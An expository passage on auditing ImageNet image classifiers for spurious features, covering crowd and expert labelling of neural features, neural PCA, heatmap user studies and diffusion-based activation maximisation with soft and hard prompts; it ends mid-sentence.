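# Finding a classifier's spurious features by describing the images that maximise its outputs

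## What the method looks for and how its parts fit together

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers in this area mostly study classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes and roughly 1,300 training pictures in each. Nobody specifies what a hummingbird is during training. The training procedure adjusts the program until its labels match the given ones, and the program can come to rely on any visual pattern that helps, including patterns that merely accompany the object, such as the feeder a hummingbird drinks from or the snow around a dog sled. When a classifier uses one of these accompanying patterns as evidence for the class, the pattern is called a spurious feature.

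One way to find spurious features is to generate pictures that maximise the classifier's output for a class, describe them in words, and check whether the descriptions mention what the class name refers to. If the pictures that score highest for "padlock" contain no padlock, the classifier has learned something other than padlocks, and the descriptions give a first idea of what it has learned.

### From pixels to a probability

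A classifier receives a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. Successive layers recombine these numbers, and the layer just before the output holds a fairly short list of them (2,048 in ResNet-50, a standard network common in this literature). In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call each entry in that list a neural feature, which is the response of one unit to the picture. They used a robust network, one trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels, because earlier work had found that units in such networks often respond to things a person can name.

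The last step is plain arithmetic. Write $\phi_j(x)$ for the response of neural feature $j$ to picture $x$. For each class $k$ the network has a weight $w_{kj}$ for every feature and a constant $b_k$, and the class score is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k.$$

A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_l e^{f_l(x)}}.$$

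Each product $w_{kj}\phi_j(x)$ is the contribution of feature $j$ to class $k$ on that picture. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, base their search for spurious features on this decomposition, which also shows how a classifier can go wrong. The score is a sum, so it can be high even when the features of the object itself contribute nothing. Suppose that on a photograph of an empty bird feeder, the features for beak and wings contribute nothing to "hummingbird", a feeder feature contributes 9, and the runner-up class totals 5. Ignoring the other classes, the softmax gives "hummingbird" about 98%. The probabilities also have to add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, so a photograph of none of the thousand objects still gets a label, sometimes with high confidence.

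### Core, spurious and harmful spurious features

Singla and Feizi first distinguish core features from spurious ones by the definition of the object. A core feature is always part of the object, while a spurious feature tends to appear alongside it without being part of it, as fingers do in pictures of the class "band aid". This distinction is about the pictures, so it doesn't determine how a given classifier uses them.

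Neuhaus and colleagues define correlated, spurious and harmful features in turn. Let $C_k$ be the set of all images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ the set of all images that contain some feature $s$, such as a bird feeder. The feature is correlated with the class if it often occurs together with the object but some images in $S$ lie outside $C_k$, since a picture can show a feeder without a hummingbird. It becomes spurious when the classifier picks it up as a feature of the class, and harmful when it is enough on its own to make the classifier predict the class with no class object in the picture. The harmful features are the ones to worry about. People use context too, and a small blur next to a feeder is more likely to be a hummingbird than the same blur next to a parked car, but a feeder alone is not a good reason to predict a hummingbird.

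A classifier can learn a spurious feature that appears in only a minority of a class's training images. Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%. They then collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, keeping only those that their robust classifier and three ordinary classifiers of different designs all labelled "hummingbird". Because of this selection, the result doesn't measure how often feeders cause the error. But the error occurs in networks that different people built, which suggests that it comes from the training images.

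Harmful spurious features come in two kinds. In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier assigns a class to images that lack the object. It labels feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as a freight car, and eucalyptus leaves as a koala. A *spurious shared feature* appears in the surroundings of two classes. Jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains with a jet as fireboats. The two kinds can coincide. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers also surround bees, so the classifier labels a photograph of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class and the bees are clearly visible.

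### Why a good test score does not reveal them

Developers usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on images set aside at random from the same collection as its training images. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy case to show why this check can fail. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve that task: judge by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three do equally well on test images with the same arrangement. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to random guessing on test images where position no longer gave away the shape. The real cases in the paper have the same structure. One pneumonia detector did well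 on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but poorly on X-rays from new ones, because it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there.

A shared feature leaves some trace in the test results, such as fountains labelled "fireboat", but a class extension leaves none. The test set has no class for empty feeders, and the feeders in hummingbird pictures help the classifier label those pictures correctly. Singla and Feizi point out that methods that start from a classifier's mistakes have the same limitation, since a classifier could use a spurious feature to get every image right, leaving no mistakes to examine.

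For each of 100 spurious features, Neuhaus and colleagues gathered 75 photographs that show the feature without the class object. They measured how well a classifier's probability for the class separates these photographs from real test images of the class, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. They compared two versions of the same network design, ConvNeXt-L. The version first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet, has 87.0% accuracy and a separation of 0.910. The version first trained on the web collection LAION-2B is more accurate, at 87.8%, but has a lower separation of 0.879. Accuracy is still somewhat informative, since a robust ResNet-50 with 57.4% accuracy reaches a separation of only 0.630, but it doesn't reliably rank models with similar accuracy.

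Testing on pictures from a different source helps only if that source breaks the link between feature and class. In text question answering, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) trained new models on the datasets that researchers use as outside tests and found that these models also rely on shortcuts. For two of the datasets, the loss of accuracy when the shortcut is missing was about five times as large. If the training set and the outside test share a shortcut, relying on it can raise the test score.

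### Explaining one picture, explaining a class

If scores don't reveal the feature, we have to look at what drives them. A *local* explanation does this for a single picture. The most common form is the heatmap, a coloured overlay on the regions that contributed most to a score, and people who label features by hand rely largely on these overlays. A heatmap can be ambiguous even when it is accurate. Singla and Feizi show one that highlights both a cougar and the wires around it. It took a second technique, which alters the picture to strengthen the unit's response, to show that the unit responded to the wires.

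The features that heatmaps reveal also depend on which pictures one looks at. Given the feeder percentages above, five hummingbird photographs drawn at random have about a one-in-six chance of showing no part of a feeder. Correct heatmaps of those five would highlight only the birds.

A *global* explanation identifies the visual content that raises a class's score in general, regardless of the picture. Activation maximisation, the search for an input that makes a chosen output respond as strongly as possible, is a natural way to get one and requires no photographs. A global explanation can show that feeders raise the score for "hummingbird", but not whether the feeder or the bird decided the label of a particular photograph.

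### Three models that do the work

The method puts three kinds of pretrained model around the classifier.

A *text-to-image diffusion model* makes the images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, with a text prompt steering every step. Most current versions do this in a compressed code, which a decoder then expands into pixels. The same prompt gives a different image for each starting noise, and a cue that recurs across these images is better evidence than a single image that happens to score highly.

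*CLIP* consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors in the same space. For example, the text "a photo of a cat" and a photograph of a cat have vectors that are close together (*Generative Models*, 2026). CLIP is trained only on matching pairs of images and captions. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the procedure computes all $N \times N$ similarities, then raises those of the true pairs and lowers the rest. The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), used 400 million pairs from the internet. In the present method, CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into the vectors that steer the diffusion model, and CLIP's similarity score lets a program compare a word with a photograph.

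CLIP does not write sentences. That requires a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text together and can caption a picture or answer questions about it. It typically has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into vectors, and a language model, which produces text from them. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) show how the two parts connect in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*. They feed in an empty image, artificially switch on one internal feature of the vision encoder, and ask the language model what it "sees". The answer describes the concept that the feature stands for.

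### The procedure, once through

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, applied activation maximisation to a robust ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For the class "padlock", this produced a wood pattern with no padlock in it.

1. *Generate.* An optimiser adjusts the prompt of a diffusion model until the resulting images score as high as possible for the class. For "padlock", this is the step that yields the wood.
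2. *Describe.* A model puts the images into words, here something like "a surface of wooden boards".
3. *Compare.* The auditor sets the description against the expected concepts, that is, the objects, parts and settings it should mention if the classifier recognises the class for the right reason. For a padlock these would be a metal body and a shackle, perhaps a chain or a gate. Wood might count as a setting, since padlocks hang on sheds and gates, but a setting with no lock in it is a warning.
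4. *Confirm.* The auditor tests whether the cue, meaning the visual element that the description names, really moves the classifier. One can show it photographs of bare planks, or add "wood" to an image prompt and count how many more of the results it labels "padlock".

Before the fourth step, the wood pattern already meets the definition of a harmful spurious feature on generated images, because the picture scored highly for "padlock" with no padlock present. Real planks may not have the same effect, since a diffusion model could add some quirk of texture that photographs lack. If the images do contain the object, that is even weaker evidence that the class has no spurious feature, because a search can find one strong trigger and miss the others. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about "dog sled", which huskies, snow, the sled itself or people in winter clothing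 may each activate.

The methods differ most in the second step. For its automatic check, DiffExplainer used segmentation. One model looks for the object named by the class in the generated image and draws a box around it, another outlines the object inside the box, and the feature counts as spurious if the object takes up too small a share of the pixels on average. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) used captions instead. A vision-language model writes a sentence about each image, and a second instance of it turns the sentences into a report on the class. UNBOX takes its description mainly from the highest-scoring words in the prompts. An earlier, related paper, *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022), captioned generated images that a classifier got wrong and treated each caption as a hypothesis to test with new images.

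"Captioning" is therefore a loose name for a family of methods that provide different information. Segmentation can establish that the padlock is missing but cannot name the wood. A caption names it, but the captioning model also tends to add or leave out details. The family is also small, and DiffExplainer, DEXTER and UNBOX all come from one group around the University of Catania. Pennisi, Palazzo and Spampinato co-wrote all three papers, so when one method outperforms another, the group is comparing its own work.

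## How people inspect a classifier's features by hand

Before researchers had programs describe what a classifier responds to, they asked people to do it. For each class, an auditor picks a few of the classifier's internal features that raise the class score, collects the training photographs that activate each one most, and asks a person whether the pattern these photographs share belongs to the object. Singla and Feizi asked paid crowd workers, while Neuhaus and colleagues asked a machine-learning researcher and had a second person check the findings.

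### Five neural features per class

Nobody can look through all of a network's neural features for every class, so Singla and Feizi rank them. For class $k$ they take all training images that the network itself labels $k$, average each feature's response over these images, and multiply the average by the feature's weight:

$$I_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\bar\phi_j^{(k)}.$$

This is the average number of points that feature $j$ adds to the score for class $k$. The five features with the highest values go to the workers.

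A worker sees two panels side by side. The left panel shows the feature in three rows:

- the five images with the strongest response, out of those that the network labels $k$;
- the same five images with a heatmap on top, in which red marks the pixels that drive the response. Just before the last layer, each feature still exists as a coarse grid of responses across the picture. Scaling this grid to run from 0 to 1 and enlarging it to the size of the photograph gives the heatmap;
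- the same five images after a *feature attack*, which changes the pixels in 25 small steps so that the feature responds more and more strongly. Whatever the feature responds to becomes exaggerated.

The right panel describes the class with the object's names, a broader category, a dictionary definition, Wikipedia links and three photographs from ImageNet's validation set.

The worker then chooses whether the red region focuses on the background, another object, or part of the main object. Each answer comes with examples, such as water behind an albatross (background), a baby in a bassinet (another object), and a cat's whiskers (part of the main object). The worker also rates their confidence from 1 to 5 and must write a reason. Five workers do each task. If most choose the background or another object, the feature counts as spurious for that class, and if most choose the main object, it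 counts as core.

Workers' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing the object's label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for "dog", since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. In the final version, workers judge whether the feature is part of the object's definition, which makes limbs core.

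Singla and Feizi recruited the workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They admitted only people with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more, rejected short generic reasons, and offered a bonus for detailed ones. Each task paid $0.10, or about $8 an hour, so a worker spent roughly 45 seconds on each feature. With five features per class and five workers per feature, each class cost $2.50 before bonuses and platform fees. The written reasons suggest that workers relied mostly on the heatmaps, since they mention the "highlighted" images (the heatmaps) more than 1,200 times and the "amplified" ones (the feature attacks) only 29 times.

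### From 232 classes to all 1,000

The first study, by Singla and Feizi, covered the 232 classes on which an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 had their highest and lowest accuracy. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) applied the same procedure to the other 768 classes.

| | First study | All 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a class and a feature | 1,160 | 5,000 |
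| Judged core | 1,000 | 4,370 |
| Judged spurious | 160 | 630 |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 | 357 |
| Classes with all five spurious | 3 | 15 |

The share of spurious features was 14% in the first study and 12% in the classes added later, so the odd selection of the first 232 classes doesn't seem to have affected the result much. In the first study, all the features of three classes, "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", were spurious. A repeat study shouldn't rely on the first paper's average of 5.66 tasks per worker, because with 205 workers that gives one answer per task instead of five. The extension's figures are consistent, since 137 workers did about 140 tasks each, which gives five answers for each of the 3,840 new pairs.

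Inspecting only the top five features per class probably misses some spurious ones. Singla and Feizi found at least 19 spurious features at every rank from one to five, with more at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, and they suggest inspecting more than five per class.

A label based on five photographs is only useful if the feature means the same thing on other photographs. To check this for the 160 spurious features, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of the class with the strongest response, showed workers the top five and the bottom five of these with heatmaps, and asked whether both groups focused on the same thing. For 152 features, or 95%, most workers said yes. The extension applied a harder check. It went down to the top 260 images, a fifth of the class, and showed workers three groups of five heatmaps. The features passed in 96.48% of core pairs but only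 86.83% of spurious ones. (The paper's main text describes a pass as a majority of workers and its appendix as at least four out of five, so it's unclear how strict the check was.)

The gap between core and spurious features makes sense because a beak is in nearly every picture of a bird, but a feeder may be in a few hundred at most. Beyond those pictures, the feature has to respond to something else. For an auditor, this means that roughly one in eight of the spurious labels describes only the photographs in a class that activate the feature most strongly.

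Workers label a feature as core or spurious for a particular class, so the same feature can get different labels. Singla and colleagues show a feature that responds to mountains, which the workers judged spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" and core for "valley" and "volcano". A spurious feature can also help the network classify an image correctly. In one photograph most of the matchstick lies outside the frame, and the network still gets the label right because of the flame. To see how often spurious features help or mislead, the paper compares images that the robust network wrongly assigned to a class with images that it assigned correctly. In 84 classes the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious responses and weaker core responses, so the spurious features were misleading the network. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed and the spurious features were helping.

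### Neural PCA: looking for what varies within a class

Ranking features by average contribution can miss those that are active on only some photographs. For example, one feature might add 2 points to the score on every hummingbird photograph, while a feeder feature adds 6 points on 15% of them and nothing on the rest. The feeder feature averages only 0.9 points and so ranks lower, although it adds three times as much as the other feature on the photographs where it is active. It can be detected by how much its contribution varies from photograph to photograph.

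Neuhaus and colleagues therefore look at variation. They use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of data points varies most. For class $k$, write $\psi_k(x)$ for the list of all contributions $w_{kj}\phi_j(x)$ on picture $x$, and $\bar\psi_k$ for its average over the training images of the class. The difference $d(x) = \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k$ shows how a picture departs from that average. The covariance matrix

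$$C = \sum_x d(x)\,d(x)^T,$$

with the sum running over the training images of the class, records which contributions rise and fall together. Its eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are directions at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue of each one measures how much the class varies along it. Neuhaus and colleagues call these directions the class's neural PCA components. Component $l$ contributes

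$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\,\Big(v_l \cdot d(x)\Big)$$

to the class score. The right-hand bracket measures how far the picture lies from the class average in direction $v_l$. The left-hand bracket is the sum of the entries of $v_l$, which converts that distance into points of score.

For example, suppose two neural features both respond to feeders, and on some photograph they contribute 3 and 4 points more than their class averages. If the component is $v_l = (0.6, 0.8)$, the distance is $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$. The entries of $v_l$ sum to 1.4, so $\alpha_l = 5 \times 1.4 = 7$, which combines the full $3 + 4$ points from both features in one number.

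Because the directions together span the whole space, nothing gets lost:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \sum_j \bar\psi_{kj} + b_k.$$

The last two terms are the same for every picture. Together they equal the average score of the class's training images, so the components account exactly for the difference between a picture's score and that average.

### Starting from grey

To see what a component stands for, Neuhaus and colleagues generate a picture that maximises it. They start from a uniformly grey image $g$ and search for the change $\delta$ that raises the component most:

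$$z_l^{(k)} = g + \underset{\|\delta\|_2 \le 30}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \alpha_l^{(k)}(g + \delta).$$

The search takes 200 steps, and a limit of 30 on the size of the change keeps the result from becoming too exaggerated. This is already activation maximisation, with the pixels being adjusted. The search starts from a plain grey image, whereas Singla and Feizi's feature attack starts from a photograph that already contains the pattern and may just strengthen it. If a feeder appears in the grey image, the network itself must link the feeder to "hummingbird".

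This step only works with an adversarially robust network. In an ordinary network, tiny pixel changes that look like noise to a person can raise almost any response, so the search produces only noise. A robust network is trained to be insensitive to such changes, so raising its response requires adding a pattern it has learned to detect, which tends to be one that people recognise too. Heatmaps are also cleaner on robust networks.

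### The labelling session

Neuhaus and colleagues computed this picture for each class's 128 highest-variance components. They kept the ten components whose pictures the network gave the highest probability of belonging to the class. The search maximised only the component, not the probability, so a high probability means that the pattern can trigger the class by itself. The selection therefore favours harmful spurious features over merely correlated ones.

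For each of the ten components, the labeller saw the generated picture, the five training images of the class with the highest $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, and heatmaps for all six. A component counted as spurious only if it met all three criteria:

1. The generated picture mainly shows an object that doesn't belong to the class.
2. The five training images consistently show this same object.
3. The heatmaps mostly highlight something other than the class object.

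The labeller spent about 45 seconds on each class on average, or about 13 hours on all 1,000, and marked 337 components. A second person reviewed these and removed the ones they disagreed with, which left 322 components in 233 classes.

Inspecting ten components in 45 seconds leaves 4.5 seconds for each. In the crowd study, each of the five workers had about ten times as long for a single feature. An expert who has seen thousands of such screens can be fast, and a bird feeder on a grey background is not hard to spot, but a subtle feature could easily be missed at this speed. The second person reviewed only what the first had marked, so they could remove false alarms but not catch missed features.

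The decomposition also allows a direct check on the labels. If a component carries the unwanted evidence, deleting its positive contributions should make the error rarer. Neuhaus and colleagues call this fix SpuFix. They tested it on ten photographs each of feeders without hummingbirds, canal-side buildings without gondolas, and US flags without flagpoles, this time chosen without using any model. The robust network labelled six of the feeder photographs as hummingbirds, eight of the canal photographs as gondolas and seven of the flag photographs as flagpoles. After the fix, these counts fell to three, four and none, and test accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.6 percentage points. Thirty photographs are a small sample, but they show that the components mean roughly what the labellers took them to mean.

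### Where the two lists disagree

The crowd found 630 spurious features in 357 classes and the researchers found 322 in 233 classes, but these counts are hard to compare because the network, the number of candidates and the criteria all differ. The researchers required a feature to trigger the class on its own, which is much stricter than requiring a heatmap to lie off the object.

To make the comparison fairer, Neuhaus and colleagues computed their PCA components on Singla and Feizi's network and took only the top five. For "hummingbird", the top five neural features all show similar things and miss the feeder, while the PCA components separate several groups of images, one of which has feeders. For "badger", three of the five neural features have exactly the same top five images, so workers effectively labelled one feature three times. PCA components overlap less because they have to point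 in different directions, but several of those for "lumbermill" still show the same tree trunks.

The class "groom" shows how noisy the crowd's labels can be. Four of its top five neural features respond to nearly the same pictures, yet workers judged three of them spurious and one core. Three of the four decisions were made by 3 votes to 2.

Neuhaus and colleagues gathered test photographs for 100 spurious features, each from a different class. For 46 of those classes, including "koala" and "freight car", the crowd study reports no spurious feature. This count favours Neuhaus and colleagues' method because they chose the classes from their own findings, a bias they warn about. Still, 46 is a lot of classes for a careful study to have missed. A class with no spurious label in Salient ImageNet may therefore still have spurious features, and an automatic method that reports one there may be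 right.

### What inspection needs and what it cannot show

Both procedures need the labelled training images, access to the network's internal responses and last-layer weights, and a robust network for the same classes. Hardly anyone deploys the robust network, and the one that Neuhaus and colleagues used is far less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, which reaches 81.2% in the same comparison. People therefore inspect a stand-in for the deployed classifier. Many of the features they find also occur in ordinary networks, but they will miss any feature that only the deployed classifier uses. The stand-in may also rely on an object's surroundings to a different degree. Singla and colleagues added noise either to the core region of images or to everything else, and found that robust ResNets depended less on the core region, relative to the rest, than ordinary ResNets did.

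The judges also need to know the subject. Anyone can tell that a feeder is not a bird, but it may take a radiologist to decide whether a bright patch on an X-ray is part of the disease, and radiologists are paid more than $8 an hour.

Singla and Feizi say that their method may not work for signals that have no location in the picture, such as gender and race. Suppose a classifier of occupations uses gender as evidence for "nurse". The heatmap would cover the person, just as it would if the classifier had learned about uniforms and stethoscopes. A worker would correctly answer that the red region is on the main object, and the majority rule would classify the feature as core. The amplified images might reveal that the feature is gender, if the workers looked at them. Lighting, image quality and blur pose the same problem.

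### Whether explanations reveal a signal nobody suspects

A person who already knows about the feeder sees it in every heatmap, but an auditor usually doesn't know about it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who don't know the spurious feature in advance.

They planted the signals themselves, so they knew which ones were spurious. In hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as spurious if adding the signal to other images pushed more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if the figure stayed below 10% for every signal and class.

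The first comparison of the explanations used a similarity score on which 1 means that two images are identical. On hand X-rays with the tag, four heatmap methods applied to the spurious network scored from 0.65 to 0.81 against the ideal map, which marks only the tag. The heatmaps for a normal network, which ignored the tag, still scored from 0.46 to 0.61 against the same map. A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. Heatmaps can also highlight the tag only on X-rays that have one, and someone who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to pick those out. When the spurious signal was blur, the methods struggled even on images that contained it.

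The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Each rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of the two groups had been told about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: a heatmap (SmoothGrad), a score for how much each of several named concepts matters to a class (TCAV), or the training images that most influenced a prediction. The median ratings were as follows.

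| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about the signals and had concept scores rejected the spurious network, with a median of 2. Concept scores test a concept that the user supplies, so that group needed to know what to test. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for participants who had not been told about the signals.

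Among people who didn't know about the spurious feature, heatmaps and concept scores lowered the median rating for the spurious network from 4 to 3 and left the normal network at 4. The paper reports the lower ratings as statistically significant, so the explanations seem to have caused some unease. But a 3 is a neutral rating, and a developer who feels neutral about a classifier will probably still deploy it. Influential training images lowered the rating for the normal network too, so they made people warier without helping them tell the two networks apart.

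Later the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the general verdict, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposed a score, comparable across different kinds of explanation, for how well an explanation method detects a signal that the user doesn't know about. The score measures how informative an explanation is, but not how people interpret it.

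The result of the user study doesn't transfer directly to the two ImageNet procedures, which differ from it in two ways that should help people find unsuspected signals. First, the auditor doesn't choose the pictures. Sorting all 1,300 training images of a class by the response of one feature brings the feeders to the top even if nobody has thought of feeders. Second, people judge only whether the marked pattern is part of the object, which is much easier than judging the whole classifier, the task Adebayo and colleagues set. How much these differences help is unknown. Both groups used ImageNet unmodified, and nobody has a full list of its spurious features, so neither group can say what share its judges missed.

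## Generating images that maximise a class output

Adjusting pixels, as Neuhaus and colleagues did, works only on a robust network. To run this search on the classifier that people use, researchers instead adjust the input to an image generator, which turns that input into something close to a photograph. The classifier then scores the generated image.

### Why searching over pixels produces noise

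Write $p_c(x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$ on picture $x$. Activation maximisation over pixels looks for

$$\hat{x} = \underset{x}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \big[-\log p_c(x) + R(x)\big],$$

where $R(x)$ is an optional penalty on pictures that look unnatural. The first term is 0 when the classifier is certain of class $c$ and grows as its probability falls. It is the same quantity that training reduces, except that training changes the network and leaves the pictures alone, while here the network stays fixed and the picture changes. The search starts from a random picture, works out for every pixel value which direction would lower the loss, moves all of them a small step that way, and repeats.

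Without the penalty, this fails on an ordinary network. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) includes an example from CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The search for "bell pepper" produced an image that strongly activates the class output and that CaffeNet labels "bell pepper", but a person sees only fine-grained noise. Starting from a photograph doesn't help, because a search that starts from a school bus can end with an image that still looks like a school bus but that the network labels "ostrich". Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

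Noise is the easy solution because many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in the class score. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, and taking any one of them from 0 to 1 would change the class score by only 0.01 points. If the search shifts every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, which is too little to see, the score rises by $150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 15$ points. That is enough to change almost any predicted label. The search can therefore reach a high score without drawing a pepper, which would require thousands of pixels to change together into a particular shape.

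### Keeping the search among natural pictures

The penalty $R(x)$ is the oldest remedy for the noise. It can, for example, raise the loss when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. This suppresses the noise but often leaves abstract shapes that are hard to name.

In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues instead used the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones. The trained generator turns a list of numbers into a picture, and the search adjusts that list to maximise the class output.

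Pennisi and colleagues object that a GAN can only draw the kinds of pictures it was trained on. They compared Nguyen's method with their own text-driven search on CaffeNet. For "bee", the GAN kept drawing bees, while the text-driven search moved towards "flower" and produced flowers without bees. The text-driven search also produced the US flag for "flagpole", and dogs, snow and trees for "dog sled". If CaffeNet uses flowers as evidence for bees, images from a generator that always draws bees won't show it.

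The comparison is by eye and doesn't show that CaffeNet prefers flowers to bees. A search can stop at any picture that scores better than its close neighbours, so flowers may be one trigger among several. Comparing the class probabilities of both sets of pictures would show which trigger is stronger. Either way, flowers that trigger "bee" on their own are a harmful spurious feature.

Carnemolla and colleagues scored image quality from 0 to 1 by using CLIP to compare each generated image with the phrases "Good photo." and "Bad photo." Two methods that rely on penalties averaged 0.37 and 0.82, Nguyen's GAN 0.74, DiffExplainer 0.89 and DEXTER 0.94. These scores measure only how good the images look, so a diffusion model trained on millions of photographs would score well even if the search had found nothing about the classifier.

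### Soft prompts

Most of this work uses the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, in which CLIP's text encoder first looks up each word or word fragment of the prompt in a table of 49,408 vectors. In a soft prompt, the researcher replaces a vector from the table with one of their own. In the simplest version of DiffExplainer, the prompt consists only of a start-of-text marker, one adjustable vector and an end-of-text marker.

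Write $G(z,t)$ for the picture that the diffusion model makes from starting noise $z$ and prompt $t$. The search looks for

$$t^* = \underset{t}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-\log p_c(G(z,t))\big].$$

In each round, the procedure generates a picture, computes the classifier's loss, and backpropagates it through the classifier, the decoder, the denoising steps and the text encoder to the prompt vector. It then updates only that vector and keeps everything else frozen. The search therefore adjusts far fewer numbers than the 150,528 in the pixel search, and every change passes through a model that produces natural-looking pictures.

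$\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over all starting noises, which Pennisi and colleagues approximate by drawing fresh noise in every round. If the noise were fixed, the vector would adapt to that particular noise and no longer produce varied pictures. Because the noise changes, adjustments that helped by luck in one round tend to cancel out over later rounds, leaving content that raises the class probability across many pictures.

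The tracing back takes a lot of computation because it has to go through every denoising step, and an ordinary diffusion model may need hundreds. DiffExplainer therefore uses a latent consistency model, which learns to jump from noise to nearly the final picture and so needs fewer than ten steps.

The adjustable vector sits in an ordinary prompt, so a researcher can put real words in front of it. With the prefix "a texture of", the search returns the texture that scores highest for the class, and with "a shape of", the shape. Because each prefix limits what the search can find, a texture found this way shows that the texture can trigger the class, but not that the classifier relies on texture more than on shape. Testing that would require comparing how strongly the two sets of pictures activate the class.

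Pennisi and colleagues name unstable convergence as a limitation. With some random seeds, the search gets stuck and produces unclear pictures. An auditor who runs it once can't tell whether an unclear picture comes from the classifier or the seed, so each class needs at least several runs.

A soft prompt also can't be read, because its vector doesn't correspond to any word. Someone has to look at the images to find out what it encodes. Pennisi's group tried a variant that has to choose one real word, and for "bee" on the robust ResNet-50 it produced "a picture of flower cluster". DEXTER develops this variant into a full method.

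### Hard prompts

DEXTER searches for a prompt made of real words, so it has to get around the problem that words are discrete. Unlike a vector, a word can't be changed slightly to see whether the loss falls.

1. *Write a template with blanks.* The short version is "a picture of a …" with one blank. The long version continues with "with … and …" until it has six blanks.
2. *Let a language model score the words.* BERT, a language model that learned to guess hidden words in text, gives a score to each of its 30,522 vocabulary entries for every blank. Left alone, it would prefer words that commonly follow "a picture of a". Carnemolla and colleagues therefore put one adjustable vector of 768 numbers in front of the template to shift BERT's preferences. The search changes only this vector.
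3. *Choose a word in a way that keeps a slope.* Simply taking the word with the highest score would stop the search, since a tiny change in the vector usually leaves the same word on top. The Gumbel-softmax adds a random number $g_j$ to the score $l_j$ of each word and computes

$$o_j = \frac{e^{(l_j+g_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(l_k+g_k)/\tau}},$$

   where $\tau$ controls how sharply the largest value dominates. The word with the largest $o_j$ goes into the prompt, and the smooth formula supplies the slopes for adjusting the vector. The random numbers follow a distribution that gives every word a chance of winning equal to its ordinary softmax probability, so less likely words get tried too.
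4. *Translate the word for CLIP.* BERT and CLIP have different vocabularies. A large table of zeros and ones, with a row for each BERT entry and a column for each CLIP entry, converts one into the other. If CLIP lacks the word, its row is all zeros and the blank gets a meaningless vector. The search learns to avoid these words because they don't help the class.
5. *Draw and score.* Stable Diffusion turns the prompt into one picture in four denoising steps, and the classifier's loss on that picture goes back along the whole chain.

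In early experiments the signal that arrived at the end of this chain was too weak, and the search was slow or didn't converge at all. Carnemolla and colleagues added a shortcut. For each blank, the procedure keeps a record of the words tried so far and the losses that followed. The word with the best record becomes the blank's *pseudo-label*, a provisional right answer. A second loss then rewards BERT for giving the pseudo-label a high probability. With $s_i$ for the probability that BERT currently gives to the pseudo-label of blank $i$, the total for one class is

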